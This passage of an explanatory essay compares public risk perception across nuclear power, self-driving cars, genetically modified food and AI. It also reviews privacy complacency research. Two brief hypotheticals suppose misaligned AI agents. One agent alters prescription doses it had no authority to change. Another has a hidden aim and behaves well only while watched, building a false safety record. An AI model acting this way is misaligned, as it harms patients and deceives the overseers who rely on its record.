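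To estimate how power plants would have operated if the reactors had stayed open, Jarvis and colleagues trained a machine learning model on data about electricity demand, weather, fuel prices and plant output. They used it to predict each plant's hourly output with and without the closures. The closures cut nuclear output by 53 TWh a year. Hard coal replaced 28.5 TWh of this, imports about 10 and gas about 8, with brown coal supplying most of the rest. They then used each plant's emissions and earlier research on the health effects of pollution to estimate that the closures caused about 1,100 additional deaths a year.

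| Effect of the closures | Estimated yearly cost (2017 dollars) |
|---|---|
| Deaths from air pollution | $8.7 billion |
| Carbon dioxide emissions | $1.8 billion |
| More expensive generation and imports | $1.6 billion |
| Illness from air pollution | $0.2 billion |
| Lower costs from nuclear accidents and waste | −$0.2 billion |

The total was about $12 billion a year, but it depended heavily on the assumptions. When Jarvis and colleagues estimated deaths using readings from air pollution monitors near the plants instead of reported emissions, the cost of those deaths fell from $8.7 billion to $4.3 billion. In the version published in 2022, they put the total at €3 billion to €8 billion a year. Campaigners have used much higher numbers. WePlanet (2026), an environmental group that supports nuclear power, attributed 24,000 deaths to the phase-out, assuming that coal replaced 98 per cent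 of the lost electricity until 2023.

The monetary totals also depend on the value of a statistical life, which is the amount a population would pay to prevent one expected death. If 100,000 people would each pay $79 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying, the value is $7.9 million, the figure used in the 2020 study. Using a lower estimate of $3 million reduced the total cost to $6.4 billion. Probability neglect makes such values hard to obtain from surveys. When Sunstein's law students were given the plain description, their answers implied a value of $71 million for a risk of 1 in a million and $19 million for a risk of 1 in 100,000. Economists can study the extra wages people earn in dangerous jobs instead of asking hypothetical questions, but counting harms still requires a judgment about what each harm is worth.

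Jarvis and colleagues calculated how likely an accident would have to be to justify the closures. They assumed that the phase-out would reduce nuclear output for 21 years at a total cost of about $250 billion, and that an accident like Fukushima would cost $750 billion. The closures would break even only if such an accident had a 33 per cent chance of happening in Germany during those years. They cited an estimate that the world has a 50 per cent chance of an accident on that scale every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4 per cent of the world's reactors, so its share of the risk over 21 years was about 1 per cent or less. At the published study's lowest cost of €3 billion a year, the break-even chance falls to roughly 9 per cent, still well above Germany's estimated risk.

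Consent and fairness do not clearly favour the closures, because they count against coal as well as nuclear power. One could argue that Germans were entitled to refuse a nuclear risk they had not chosen, and 81 per cent of them supported the phase-out in 2015. But the people who breathed the extra coal smoke had not chosen that risk either, and some of the pollution crossed into other countries.

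Japan's shutdown of its reactors also harmed people by making electricity more expensive. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi found that people used less electricity as prices rose, and that deaths in very cold weather increased. They estimated at least 1,280 additional deaths from 2011 to 2014, slightly more than the number then linked to the evacuation around Fukushima. The effect of prices is hard to isolate because the Japanese government was also urging people to save electricity, which could have left some homes colder even without higher prices.

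### How safe self-driving cars have to be

Self-driving cars are a closer comparison with AI agents, and they have the longest public record of any autonomous machine operating around people who did not choose to use it. Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan (2021) surveyed more than 4,500 people for *How safe is safe enough?* and found that many would not want to ride in a self-driving car unless it was far safer than the average human driver.

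Researchers have given two main reasons why people resist self-driving cars. One is algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on a machine even when it performs as well as a person. The other is that most people think they drive better than average, so a car that only beats the average driver seems worse to them than their own driving. In *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement of AI*, Rafe and Das (2026) reviewed this research and added that people feel more outrage when a machine causes harm than when a person causes the same harm.

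A careful driver can sensibly demand that a self-driving car be safer than the average driver. The average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, and if a careful driver crashes half as often as the average, the car must be at least twice as safe as the average to be worth using. This does not justify banning self-driving cars for other people, because those cars would replace bad drivers as well as good ones. Rafe and Das cited a US survey in which people preferred less automation for themselves than for others because they rated their own driving highly.

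The evidence on crashes is encouraging but incomplete. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, a company that operates driverless taxis, compared 56.7 million miles driven by its cars up to January 2025 with the record of human drivers in the same cities. The cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury or death, with a margin of error from 39 to 99 per cent. The distance was too short to compare deaths alone. Rafe and Das gave an official estimate of 36,640 deaths on US roads in 2025, or about 1.1 for every 100 million miles, and at that rate human drivers would cause fewer than one death in 56.7 million miles.

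Public acceptance was far behind this record. In a 2025 survey by AAA, a US motoring organisation, only 13 per cent of drivers said they would trust a self-driving vehicle enough to ride in one, up from 9 per cent a year earlier, and about six in ten were afraid to. Concern about human drivers does not seem to increase acceptance much. Rafe and Das analysed a 2024 national survey and found that people who were more worried about dangerous driving in their area rated AI driving slightly higher than did others with the same general attitude to AI. But the more worried people were also less enthusiastic about AI in general, and the two effects almost cancelled out.

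People who think policy should count harms argue that waiting for near-perfect self-driving cars can lead to more deaths. If self-driving cars did a tenth of US driving and caused 20 per cent fewer deaths per mile than human drivers, they would prevent about 730 deaths a year. Waiting ten years for something better would mean about 7,300 more deaths. This assumes that the early cars are safer and that a few shocking crashes would not lead the public to reject the technology for more than ten years.

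### Counting the cost of refusing an agent

The same reasoning suggests that regulators should compare an AI agent with the people or software it would replace, and count the benefits lost when they refuse or delay the agent. Sunstein (2005), in *Precautions against What?*, argued that no policy can be cautious about everything, because every precaution creates hazards of its own.

Suppose a hospital's staff make 60 serious prescription errors a year. An agent that checks and corrects prescriptions would prevent 50 of them but cause 5 new ones by changing doses it had no authority to change. Refusing the agent would mean 45 more serious errors a year. But journalists could interview the five patients the agent harmed, while nobody could tell which patients would have been harmed without it. Public reports of agents' failures would be easier to judge if they also gave the number of tasks the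 agents had performed, much as Our World in Data gives deaths from each energy source per unit of electricity generated.

Reassurance alone may not reduce dread. Sunstein cited studies in which discussing an unlikely danger made people more worried, even when the discussion was mostly trustworthy assurances that the risk was tiny. He also regarded fear as a harm in itself, since it is unpleasant and leads people to take wasteful precautions. A government could therefore be right to regulate a nearly harmless agent if the rule reduced fear enough to justify its cost.

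### When there is no record of harm

The hospital calculation leaves out rare disasters. A faulty update might cause the agent to alter 10,000 prescriptions before anyone noticed. If the chance of this is 1 per cent a year, it adds 100 expected errors a year and the hospital should refuse the agent. If the chance is 0.1 per cent, it adds only 10 and the agent is still worth using.

Accident records cannot yet show how much harm autonomous AI agents are likely to cause. Researchers studying nuclear power can draw on decades of reactor operation and medical research, and those studying cars have police reports and millions of miles of driving. The record of misaligned agents is too short to reveal the risk of rare disasters, and many of their unwanted actions may never be discovered. An agent with a hidden aim might even behave well while people were watching it, and so build up a reassuring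 record.

Sunstein accepted that his argument was weaker in such cases. When people cannot assign probabilities, he wrote, they "might do well to focus on the worst case". The maximin rule does this by choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the hospital example, it would reject the agent because 10,000 errors are worse than 60. But it would do so however unlikely the faulty update was and however many ordinary errors the agent prevented.

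The break-even method from the German study is less extreme and does not require an exact probability. The agent prevents 45 errors in an ordinary year and might cause 10,000 in a disaster, so it is worth using if the yearly chance of disaster is below 0.45 per cent, or about 1 in 220. If tests of the agent and the hospital's other safeguards all suggest a chance near 1 in 100,000, the hospital can use it without knowing the precise figure. If informed estimates range from 1 in 20 to 1 in 100,000, the hospital cannot decide by counting harms alone, and has to consider whether it could reverse the damage and whether its patients would agree to the risk.

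## The view that trust, values and benefits matter more than the features of the risk

Some researchers think that a person's attitude to a technology depends less on its dangers than on whether they trust the people in charge, whether the technology offends their values, and what they expect to gain from it. On this view, two people could agree about how new and controllable an AI agent is and still disagree about whether anyone should deploy it. Slovic and Sunstein, by contrast, both study public dread mainly as a reaction to a technology's dangers, though they disagree about how much weight it deserves.

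### How much dread explains

The psychologist Lennart Sjöberg, the most persistent critic of the psychometric approach, argued in *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes* (2002) that dread and novelty seemed so powerful only because researchers had averaged everyone's answers. These factors explained 60 per cent or more of the variance in perceived risk when researchers used averages, but about 20 per cent when they used individual answers. Knowing how someone rates a technology on every psychometric quality would then reduce the typical error in guessing how risky they think it is by only about 11 per cent.

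Other surveys gave similar figures. *Aggregate, Disaggregate, and Hybrid Analyses of Ecological Risk Perceptions* (Willis, DeKay and colleagues, 2005) reviewed one by Gardner and Gould in which four qualities explained an average of 29 per cent of the differences between people. The share ranged from 14 per cent for nuclear weapons in one US state to 46 per cent for handguns in another. In a survey of 13 hazards by Marris and colleagues, the average was 24 per cent.

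Slovic had published a partial answer well before Sjöberg's 2002 paper. In 1988, he and Nancy Kraus asked 96 people to judge the riskiness of 32 unnamed hazards, each described by seven qualities. They then tested how well the qualities predicted which hazards each person would find riskier. For the median person, the qualities explained 69 per cent of the variance in the judgments, compared with 94 per cent when they averaged everyone's answers first. So the qualities could predict an individual's judgments well, as long as the comparison was between hazards and not between people.

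The 69 per cent figure is somewhat inflated. With seven qualities and only 32 hazards, even random answers would produce about 23 per cent on average, and a standard correction for this lowers the median to about 60 per cent. The participants also knew little about each hazard except the listed qualities, whereas people who judge a real technology know its name and may have strong feelings about it.

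Willis and colleagues pointed out that Sjöberg's comparison had changed two things at once. The older studies averaged answers across people and compared hazards, while the critical studies kept individual answers and compared people. Bronfman, Cifuentes and colleagues (2007), in *Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm*, separated the two changes using ratings from Santiago, Chile, and found that each reduced the explained variance by a similar amount. Sjöberg was right that the psychometric factors are weak at explaining why one person fears an agent more than another person does, but they can still help explain why people fear a self-driving car more than a chatbot.

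Sjöberg also doubted that dread makes people judge a technology as risky. Someone who already believes that a reactor could kill thousands will dread it, so the dread may result from the belief. A survey that measures both at the same time cannot establish which came first.

He thought researchers had overlooked a more important factor, the belief that a technology tampers with nature. *Perceived risk and tampering with nature* (Sjöberg, 2000) reported surveys about nuclear waste and a Chernobyl-type accident in which this belief predicted perceived risk much better than the usual factors. These factors added little or nothing when he analysed them together with the belief. But people may call a technology unnatural because they already fear it, so his objection to dread also applies to his own factor. Even with a factor for unnatural and immoral risk included, his analysis explained only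 28 per cent of the differences between people in perceived risk for nuclear waste and 20 per cent for the accident.

### Genetic engineering in medicine and food

Genetic engineering is a good test of this view because people have accepted some of its uses much more readily than others. Diabetics have injected insulin made by genetically engineered bacteria since the 1980s, with little public protest. Genetically modified (GM) food has met much more resistance. In the European Union's 2010 Eurobarometer survey, 23 per cent of respondents agreed that developing GM food should be encouraged, and 61 per cent disagreed. A majority approved of gene therapy to treat disease, usually provided that strict laws governed it.

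Both uses were new and hard for lay people to understand, so unknown risk alone does not explain the gap. The benefits differed more, since insulin keeps patients alive, while the first GM crops mainly helped farmers control weeds and insects and gave shoppers little they could notice. Consent also differed, because patients agree to treatment, often after talking to a doctor, while shoppers could eat GM ingredients without knowing it. Slovic's qualities can therefore explain part of the gap.

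Perceived benefits can also change how risky a technology seems. Ali Alhakami and Slovic found in 1994 that people who saw a technology as more beneficial tended to see it as less risky. Actual risks and benefits might be expected to rise together among technologies in use, because society has less reason to keep a dangerous technology that does little good. Slovic and his colleagues explained the finding by the affect heuristic, in which people base their judgments of both risk and benefit on a quick feeling that something is good or bad.

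Melissa Finucane, Slovic and two colleagues tested the explanation in 2000. The inverse relationship became stronger when participants had to answer under time pressure, which left less room for analysis. In a second experiment, participants received information about only the risk or only the benefit of a technology such as nuclear power. Those who read that its benefits were high often lowered their estimate of its risk, although they had learned nothing new about it. Because the experimenters controlled the information, the second experiment is better evidence of cause and effect than a survey correlation. It also suggests that a company could make an AI agent seem safer just by advertising how much time it saves.

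### Siegrist's model of trust

Most people cannot check the safety of a GM crop themselves, so they have to rely on scientists, companies and regulators. Michael Siegrist, a Swiss psychologist, proposed that people who trust these groups expect larger benefits and smaller risks, which in turn makes them more willing to accept the technology. In a paper on gene technology in *Risk Analysis* (2000), he found that this model fitted survey answers from 1,001 Swiss citizens very well.

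Trust can raise acceptance of a technology by changing how people perceive its benefits and risks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one more point of trust raises perceived benefit by 0.5 points and lowers perceived risk by 0.3. Suppose also that one more point of perceived benefit raises acceptance by 0.6 points, and one more point of perceived risk lowers it by 0.4. One more point of trust then raises acceptance by 0.30 points through benefit (0.5 × 0.6) and 0.12 through risk (0.3 × 0.4), a total of 0.42, even though the technology hasn't changed.

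People who dislike GM food for some other reason may distrust the companies that sell it, so a model that treats trust as the cause could fit the data well and still be wrong. Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon examined this possibility with British survey data in 2005 and concluded that trust in regulators was more plausibly an expression of people's general attitude to GM food than a cause of it.

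Sjöberg thought researchers had exaggerated the importance of trust. In most studies it explained only about 10 per cent of the variance in perceived risk, a correlation of about 0.3. He attributed the much stronger relationship in a 1999 study by Siegrist to its questionnaire, which measured trust and risk with similar agree-or-disagree statements. People who tend to agree with such statements, or who answer them all according to their general attitude, make the two seem more closely related than they are.

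Sjöberg also distinguished trust in people from trust in their knowledge. Some residents interviewed in two small Swedish towns that had voted against further studies for a nuclear waste site did not distrust the industry, the experts or the authorities, but still did not want the waste. In his later surveys, the belief that science does not have all the answers predicted perceived risk better than distrust of experts or organisations did. A person could likewise think that an AI developer was honest and careful, but doubt that anyone understood its model well enough to predict what an agent would do. Publishing more about the developer's good intentions would not address that doubt.

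### Why trust may be easier to lose than to gain

Slovic argued in 1993 that bad news reduces trust more than good news increases it. He asked 103 students how much each of 45 imaginary news reports about a nuclear power plant would change their trust in its managers. Reports of failures and cover-ups had much larger effects than reports of good conduct. The only good news that substantially increased trust was the creation of a local advisory board with legal power to close the plant.

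Sjöberg objected that Slovic had measured only what students thought would happen to their trust. Researchers would have to follow people's trust before and after actual events to find out whether it is harder to regain.

Still, there is a sensible reason to expect people to lose trust faster than they gain it. Suppose that an honest developer conceals one serious fault in 100, and a dishonest one conceals one in five. An observer who learns of a concealed fault should multiply the odds that the developer is dishonest by 20. If the developer instead discloses a fault, the odds of honesty rise only by a factor of 0.99 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.24. About 14 disclosures would cancel out one concealment. Under these assumptions, someone who loses trust quickly and regains it slowly is reasoning correctly.

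### Moral opposition to modified food

Some people's opposition to GM food does not seem to depend on trust or benefits. Sydney Scott, Yoel Inbar and Paul Rozin surveyed Americans for *Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food in the United States* (2016) and found that 64 per cent opposed it. Of these opponents, 71 per cent, or about 45 per cent of the whole sample, agreed that it should be prohibited no matter how large its benefits and how small its risks. This group, whom the researchers called absolutists, reported more disgust at the thought of eating GM food than other people did. Disgust also predicted support for legal restrictions, even after the researchers accounted for people's assessments of risk and benefit.

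If absolutists mean what they say, better safety data will not persuade them. But people can easily express strong dislike by agreeing with a strongly worded survey statement. Edward Royzman and colleagues later argued that most opposition still comes from the belief that GM food is unsafe and of little use. People who believe this may find it hard to imagine GM food with no risks and large benefits, so when asked about it, they may answer about the real product instead.

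Few people are likely to feel the same disgust at an agent that books flights. Moral objections are easier to imagine when an agent would replace a judge or a carer, because some people may think a human should do that work however well the agent performs.

### Vermont's labels

In July 2016, Vermont became the first US state to require labels on genetically engineered food. Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk, in *Mandatory Labels Can Improve Attitudes toward Genetically Engineered Food* (2018), found that the labels reduced opposition to the food. Some scientists and food companies had feared that labels would look like warnings and increase opposition.

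Kolodinsky and Lusk compared the change in Vermonters' opposition with the change in the rest of the country over the same period, a method called difference-in-differences. If opposition fell by 10 points in Vermont and rose by 2 elsewhere, for example, the estimated effect of the labels would be a 12-point fall. This method removes the influence of anything that changed attitudes equally everywhere, such as national news. They estimated that the labels reduced opposition by 19 per cent.

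The labels did not make the food safer, so the finding suggests that attitudes to a technology can improve while the risk stays the same. Kolodinsky and Lusk suggested that labels gave shoppers a greater sense of control, because they could now avoid GM food if they wanted to. This fits the older finding that people accept risks more readily when they choose them.

Several other explanations fit equally well. Openness may have led shoppers to trust food companies more. Seeing the label on products they had eaten for years may have convinced them that GM food was ordinary. Campaigners had got the law they wanted and had less reason to keep the subject in the news. The study did not measure perceived control separately, so it cannot show which of these mattered. Vermont was only one state, and the figures for Vermont and the rest of the country came from separate surveys. Congress replaced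 the state law with a weaker national one within a month, although many companies had already changed their packaging.

The labels gave shoppers some actual control over what they ate, but the law exempted restaurant meals and meat from animals raised on GM feed. A label on an AI agent's email would give the recipient even less control. It would let them decide how to reply, but only after the agent had read their earlier messages.

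The fall in opposition is also relevant to the claim that nearly half of Americans are absolutists, who object to GM food whatever its risks and benefits. Labels should not have changed an absolutist's views. Perhaps only the less committed opponents in Vermont softened, or perhaps some objections that seemed absolute were partly about secrecy.

### Cultural cognition

People in the same country who face the same technology and read the same news still disagree about risk, often along political lines. The legal scholar Dan Kahan sets out one explanation in *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*. It builds on an older theory that people form beliefs about risk that reflect and reinforce their preferred way of life. The theory distinguishes people by whether they favour hierarchy or equality and whether they put the individual or the community first. Someone who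 values free enterprise, for instance, may resist evidence that an industry is dangerous because that evidence would justify restricting the industry. Kahan added psychological mechanisms, such as a tendency to believe experts who seem to share one's values.

In an experiment published in 2009, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues tested the idea on nanotechnology, which few Americans knew much about. People with different worldviews had similar opinions of its risks and benefits when they were given no information. Among those who read the same balanced information, opinions divided along cultural lines, which is hard to explain if people respond only to a technology's features.

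Sjöberg found that worldviews explained little of perceived risk in his surveys. One defence of worldviews as an explanation was that the questionnaires measured them badly, which would make any correlation look weaker. Sjöberg replied that the scales were reliable enough to rule this out. If a scale has a reliability of 0.7, correcting for measurement error would raise a correlation of 0.20 only to about 0.24. Worldviews may matter a great deal for a few politically charged technologies and very little for most others.

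The legal dispute is about how governments should treat such beliefs. Sunstein attributed disagreements about risk mainly to errors of reasoning. Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, argued against him that cultural values shape popular views of risk so thoroughly that regulators should not treat them simply as mistakes. But a fear can express someone's values and also contain a factual claim. A patient who values human judgment may fear that an agent will corrupt hospital records. Tests can show how often it does, but not how much weight the hospital should give the patient's wish for a human to be in charge.

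### How the public and experts weigh the risks of AI

In *Misalignments in AI Perception*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) measured how much risk and benefit each contribute to people's opinions of AI. They surveyed 1,100 members of the German public, selected to match the population on age, gender, region and social status, and 119 academics who worked on AI. Each participant saw 15 statements, drawn at random from a list of 71, about what AI might do within ten years. The statements ranged from "supports me as a helper in my tasks" to "destroys humanity". Participants rated how likely and how useful each one was, how risky it was for them personally, and how positive or negative it was overall.

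Brauner and colleagues converted the ratings to a scale from −100 to +100 and averaged each person's answers. They then used regression to predict a person's overall rating from their ratings of risk and benefit:

| | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Average perceived risk | 34.7 | 19.3 |
| Average perceived benefit | −5.2 | 15.3 |
| Average overall rating | −19.7 | −4.0 |
| Coefficient for risk | −0.361 | −0.195 |
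| Coefficient for benefit | 0.703 | 0.623 |
| Share of variance explained | 82% | 55% |

When two members of the public gave the same rating for benefit, but one rated risk 10 points higher, that person's overall rating was about 3.6 points lower. Among experts, the difference was about 2 points. Benefit counted about twice as much as risk for the public and about three times as much for experts.

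The public was more negative than the experts because it expected AI to be riskier and less useful, not because it weighted risk and benefit differently. If the experts' average ratings of risk and benefit are put into the public's equation, the predicted overall rating is about zero, slightly better than the experts' actual rating of −4. By the public's weights, the disagreement about benefit accounts for about 14 points of the gap and the disagreement about risk for about 6. For example, both groups saw almost the same risk in AI making "independent decisions that affect our lives" (53 for the public and 50 for experts), but experts rated its benefit at 19 and the public at −10.

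Even the difference in weights depends on whether one compares people or statements, the same distinction that complicated Sjöberg's criticism. When Brauner and colleagues compared the 71 statements, the coefficients for risk were nearly equal, at −0.504 for the public and −0.483 for experts. Members of the public who saw more risk in AI generally were noticeably more negative about it than other members of the public, but the public and the experts rated risky uses of AI lower by about the same amount.

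The expert sample also has weaknesses. Brauner and colleagues recruited the experts through their own contacts and published email addresses, and 62 of the 119 described their knowledge of AI as "basic" or "well-informed" rather than expert. Each expert rated 15 statements, so only about 25 rated any one statement.

Sjöberg's complaint about similar questions also applies here. Asking whether something is "useful" is close to asking whether it is "positive", and the public's answers to the two questions had a correlation of 0.87. Some of the apparent predictive power of perceived benefit may come from that overlap. The public's ratings of risk and benefit had a correlation of −0.64, as the affect heuristic would predict, but among experts it was only −0.30. *Artificial Intelligence in the Eyes of Society* (Gabbiadini, Durante and colleagues, 2024) reported a correlation of −0.31 between the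 perceived social risk and social value of AI in a younger, international sample of about 290 people, so the strength of the relationship varies considerably between groups and questionnaires.

Medical AI does not seem to have the same advantage as medical uses of genetic engineering. In Gabbiadini and colleagues' main study, participants rated medical applications such as assisted surgery as the riskiest of those they considered. In the German survey, the public gave AI that "decides on medical treatments" an overall rating of −15, but gave AI that "carries out medical diagnoses" +16. Both could help patients, so a medical benefit was not enough to make people comfortable with letting AI decide on treatment.

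The German researchers also published a separate analysis of the public's answers. *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks* (Dolan, 2025) quoted Brauner's suggestion that developers who want more acceptance might do better to emphasise concrete benefits than to reduce risks. Brauner called the finding controversial, given the real dangers. The survey did not test whether emphasising benefits would increase acceptance, and greater acceptance would not make an agent less likely to take a misaligned action. When participants chose the most important aim for governing AI, 45 per cent chose human control and oversight, more than any other aim.

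### The partisan reversal on AI

The clearest sign that opinions of AI can move independently of the technology comes from US politics. The National AI Opinion Monitor, a series of surveys led by Rutgers University, asked Americans whether they had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* gives the results by party:

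| Confidence in AI to act in the public interest | Late 2024 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 56% | 44% |
| Republicans | 45% | 56% |

Overall confidence barely changed, standing at 46 per cent in 2026, because two large movements in opposite directions largely offset each other. AI became much more capable in those two years, but that change was the same for both parties. If people judged AI only by shared features such as newness or catastrophic potential, confidence should have moved in the same direction in both parties.

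A more likely cause is that both Democrats and Republicans may have come to see AI as a Republican project. Between the surveys, the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican whose administration promoted the technology. The surveys did not test this explanation, and some of the movement could also reflect people changing party. The respondents came from online panels that were not random samples, although Rutgers weighted them to match the population.

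The reversal fits changing political loyalties better than it fits the simplest form of cultural cognition, because people's basic preferences for equality or hierarchy are unlikely to have changed much in two years. The result is still consistent with Kahan's theory if AI's political meaning changed while those preferences stayed the same, but the theory would then need a way to predict which technologies will change meaning and when.

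Confidence also had a limited connection with what people wanted the government to do. Republicans had become the more trusting party, but in 2026, 57 per cent of them still thought that AI should be strictly regulated, compared with 62 per cent of Democrats. This gap was 5 points, while the gap in confidence was 12. Few Americans in any group wanted AI to make important decisions about people without supervision.

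## The view that the larger danger is complacency

Sunstein and other critics of dread worry that people fear some technologies more than the harm justifies. Complacency is the opposite error of giving a risk less attention or concern than it warrants. Useful, familiar technologies that spread slowly seem especially likely to produce complacency, because they have few of the qualities that arouse dread. People who use something every day without trouble may stop thinking of it as a risk.

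Gradual change can also hide how much risk a person has accepted. Suppose someone lets an AI agent read their calendar, then their email, then their bank statements, and each new permission adds an independent 1 per cent yearly chance of a serious loss. Each step looks too small to worry about, but after ten permissions the chance of at least one serious loss is almost 10 per cent a year. The same person might have refused all ten if the agent had asked for them together.

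Surveillance is the best-studied case of a technology that people often dislike but seldom refuse. Many object to companies and governments collecting information about them, yet few give up the phones and websites that make it possible.

### What changed after the Snowden disclosures

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, leaked documents showing that the agency collected Americans' phone records in bulk and obtained data from large technology companies. Americans were almost equally divided in 2014 over whether the leaks had served or harmed the public interest, according to Pew Research Center's *The state of privacy in post-Snowden America*.

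*Americans' Privacy Strategies Post-Snowden* (Shelton, Rainie and Madden, 2015) surveyed 475 US adults about 18 months after the first reports of the surveillance programmes, and 87 per cent had heard of the programmes. Among those who had, 61 per cent said they had become less confident that the programmes served the public interest, but only 34 per cent had taken even one step to hide information from the government, such as changing their social media settings or avoiding certain words online. Most of the steps were simple, and no more than 10 per cent had used stronger measures such as encryption or anonymity software (*Snowden leaks lead Americans to scale back online activity, survey finds*, Los Angeles Times, 2015).

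People may exaggerate in surveys what they have done. Preibusch (2015), in *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden*, instead measured what US web users did between May 2013 and January 2014. In the week after the first Snowden reports, the share of people using Microsoft's search engine, Bing, who searched for "privacy" rose by at most 0.003 percentage points. The share searching for Britain's "royal baby" rose by 1.5 points on the day Prince George was born. Visits to web pages about privacy rose by 4 per cent in the first week, then fell below their earlier level. Tor, a system that conceals what its users look at online, gained at most 15,000 US users. News coverage of Snowden and surveillance continued throughout the period. Much of the data came from Microsoft products, so Preibusch could have missed people who responded by no longer using them.

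The law changed more than people's habits did. By 2015 a court had ruled the phone records programme unlawful, Congress had turned against it and the president had ordered it to end. Gizmodo's *You're Way Less Apathetic About Privacy Than You Realize* quoted Snowden, who credited these changes to an informed public. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but a researcher who looked only at browser settings would have missed these changes, which were the most important response to the leaks.

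People can also object to surveillance without feeling that it endangers them. In the survey by Shelton and colleagues, 52 per cent were concerned about government surveillance of Americans' data and communications in general, but only 38 per cent were concerned about monitoring of their own email. A majority thought it unacceptable for the government to monitor US citizens. Someone who objects on principle wants the surveillance stopped, but has little reason to encrypt messages they don't mind anyone reading.

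### The privacy paradox and its critics

The privacy paradox is the gap between what people say about privacy and what they do. Solove (2021), in *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox*, reviewed the studies behind it. In one, researchers in Germany let people buy a DVD from either of two online shops. One charged a euro less but asked for the buyer's date of birth and monthly income, while the other asked for a year of birth and a favourite colour. Nearly everyone chose the cheaper shop, although 95 per cent had said they were interested in protecting their personal information. In another study, people rated the automatic scanning of their Gmail messages at 7.63 out of 10 for intrusiveness, but only about 35 per cent would pay for a service without it, and the median price they would pay was $15 a year.

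Some commentators conclude that people care little about privacy and that governments should regulate it less. Others blame biases and manipulation for people's failure to act on what they value. Solove argued that there is no privacy paradox, because choosing a shop is a decision about one particular risk, while a survey answer about privacy expresses a general value. A buyer may care a great deal about privacy and still give a shop their date of birth because they doubt that the shop will misuse it.

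Concern does predict some behaviour. *Online privacy concerns and privacy management* (Baruh, Secinti and Cemalcilar, 2017) combined 166 studies with 75,269 participants. People who were more concerned about privacy were just as likely to use social networks, but they used other online services less, shared less information and took more protective measures. A later meta-analysis concluded that the privacy paradox was real, but *Does the privacy paradox exist?* (Dienlin and Sun, 2021) disputed its logic and called some of its results implausible.

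These correlations cannot rule out complacency, however. They show that worried people protect themselves more than unworried people do, but both groups could still be doing far too little.

Cofone (2026), in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, tested whether people give away data because a reward tempts them or because they are unsure of the risk. He offered 357 Americans a $7 Starbucks voucher if a promotional website could publish their name and favourite drink, or a $5 voucher if it could not. They could choose at once, or wait a week for more information about the website. People who feared temptation should want to commit early to the private option, while people unsure of the risk should want to wait. Both vouchers were reduced by $1 for waiting in one group and for choosing at once in another.

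| | Waited | Chose the private voucher at once |
|---|---|---|
| No charge | 22% | 25% |
| Waiting cost $1 | 14% | 20% |
| Choosing at once cost $1 | 61% | 10% |

Cofone concluded that people valued flexibility more than commitment, and so that uncertainty mattered more than temptation. The evidence for this is weak. Seventeen people (14 per cent) paid to wait and 12 (10 per cent) paid to commit, a difference that could easily be chance. The jump to 61 per cent is much larger, but all the vouchers arrived on the same day, so anyone in that group who wanted an extra dollar only had to wait for it. When waiting was free, 78 per cent decided without the extra information.

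### When more control leads to more disclosure

In *Misplaced Confidences* (2013), Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein reported three experiments on a different explanation for careless disclosure. They thought people who control the release of information pay too little attention to what others might do with it afterwards.

In the first experiment, 132 students answered up to 40 questions for a new campus networking site, and could skip any they liked. The researchers told one group that the site would publish everyone's profile, and the other that it would publish half of the profiles, chosen at random. Random selection was meant to make students feel less in control, but it also halved the chance that anyone would see their answers. Students answered 80.8 per cent of the intrusive questions when publication was certain and only 61.5 per cent when it was random. For every 100 intrusive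 questions, the site would therefore have published about 81 answers from the first group and 31 from the second.

Brandimarte and colleagues checked whether the second group held back because they saw less point in filling in a profile that might never appear. They counted the words in answers to open-ended questions and found no significant difference between the groups. The second group also held back most on the intrusive questions, as people protecting themselves would. Still, students may have found the random draw itself strange or suspicious.

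The second experiment, with 200 students, also varied whether teaching staff could see the site. Students answered fewer intrusive questions if staff would have access and publication was left to chance, but staff access made much less difference when publication was certain. The test statistic and p-value reported for that smaller difference do not match, so it is unclear whether staff access had any effect when publication was certain. Students also reported more concern about privacy when their profile might go to other students than when it would definitely go to both students and staff.

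In the third experiment, 134 students answered ten questions about topics such as stealing, lying and taking drugs. One group read that answering a question gave the researchers permission to publish the answer. The others had to tick a box to allow publication, either one box for all their answers or a separate box for each. Every student with a single box ticked it. The share of answers that students gave and agreed to publish was about 25 percentage points higher with a single box than with no box, and 36 points higher with a box for each question. Another group had the single box and three more for permission to publish their gender, age and country of birth. All of them agreed, although those details made them much easier to identify.

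All the students could have stopped publication by leaving questions blank, so the boxes mainly made their control more obvious. Brandimarte and colleagues acknowledged that no objective standard shows when someone has disclosed too much, but they argued that the students had responded to things that did not affect their risk, such as a tick box, and ignored things that did, such as how easily a reader could identify them.

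The experiments used students and mild secrets, so the size of the effect may not carry over to AI agents. But people who use agents could make the same mistake. If an agent lets them choose exactly which folders it can read, they might think less about where it could send what it finds there.

### Digital resignation

Some people may give up their data because they think they have already lost control of it. In *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation* (2019), Draper and Turow described people who want to control the information companies hold about them but feel unable to. They called this condition "digital resignation" and argued that it is a rational response to surveillance, and that companies' routine practices encourage it.

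The idea grew out of a national survey of Americans. More than half did not want to lose control of their information but believed they already had, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Americans Resigned to Giving Up Personal Data, Study Finds*. *The Tradeoff Fallacy* (Turow, Hennessy and Draper, 2015) reported that most respondents did not consider trading data for discounts a fair deal, although marketers had long claimed that people made this trade knowingly.

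Turow and colleagues found that people who knew more about what marketers do with data accepted more of these deals, not fewer, as we would expect if ignorance explained acceptance. This fits resignation, since people who understand the system best may see most clearly how little one refusal achieves. It also fits a less gloomy explanation, that people who know more about marketing have learned that trading data for a supermarket discount rarely leads to serious harm.

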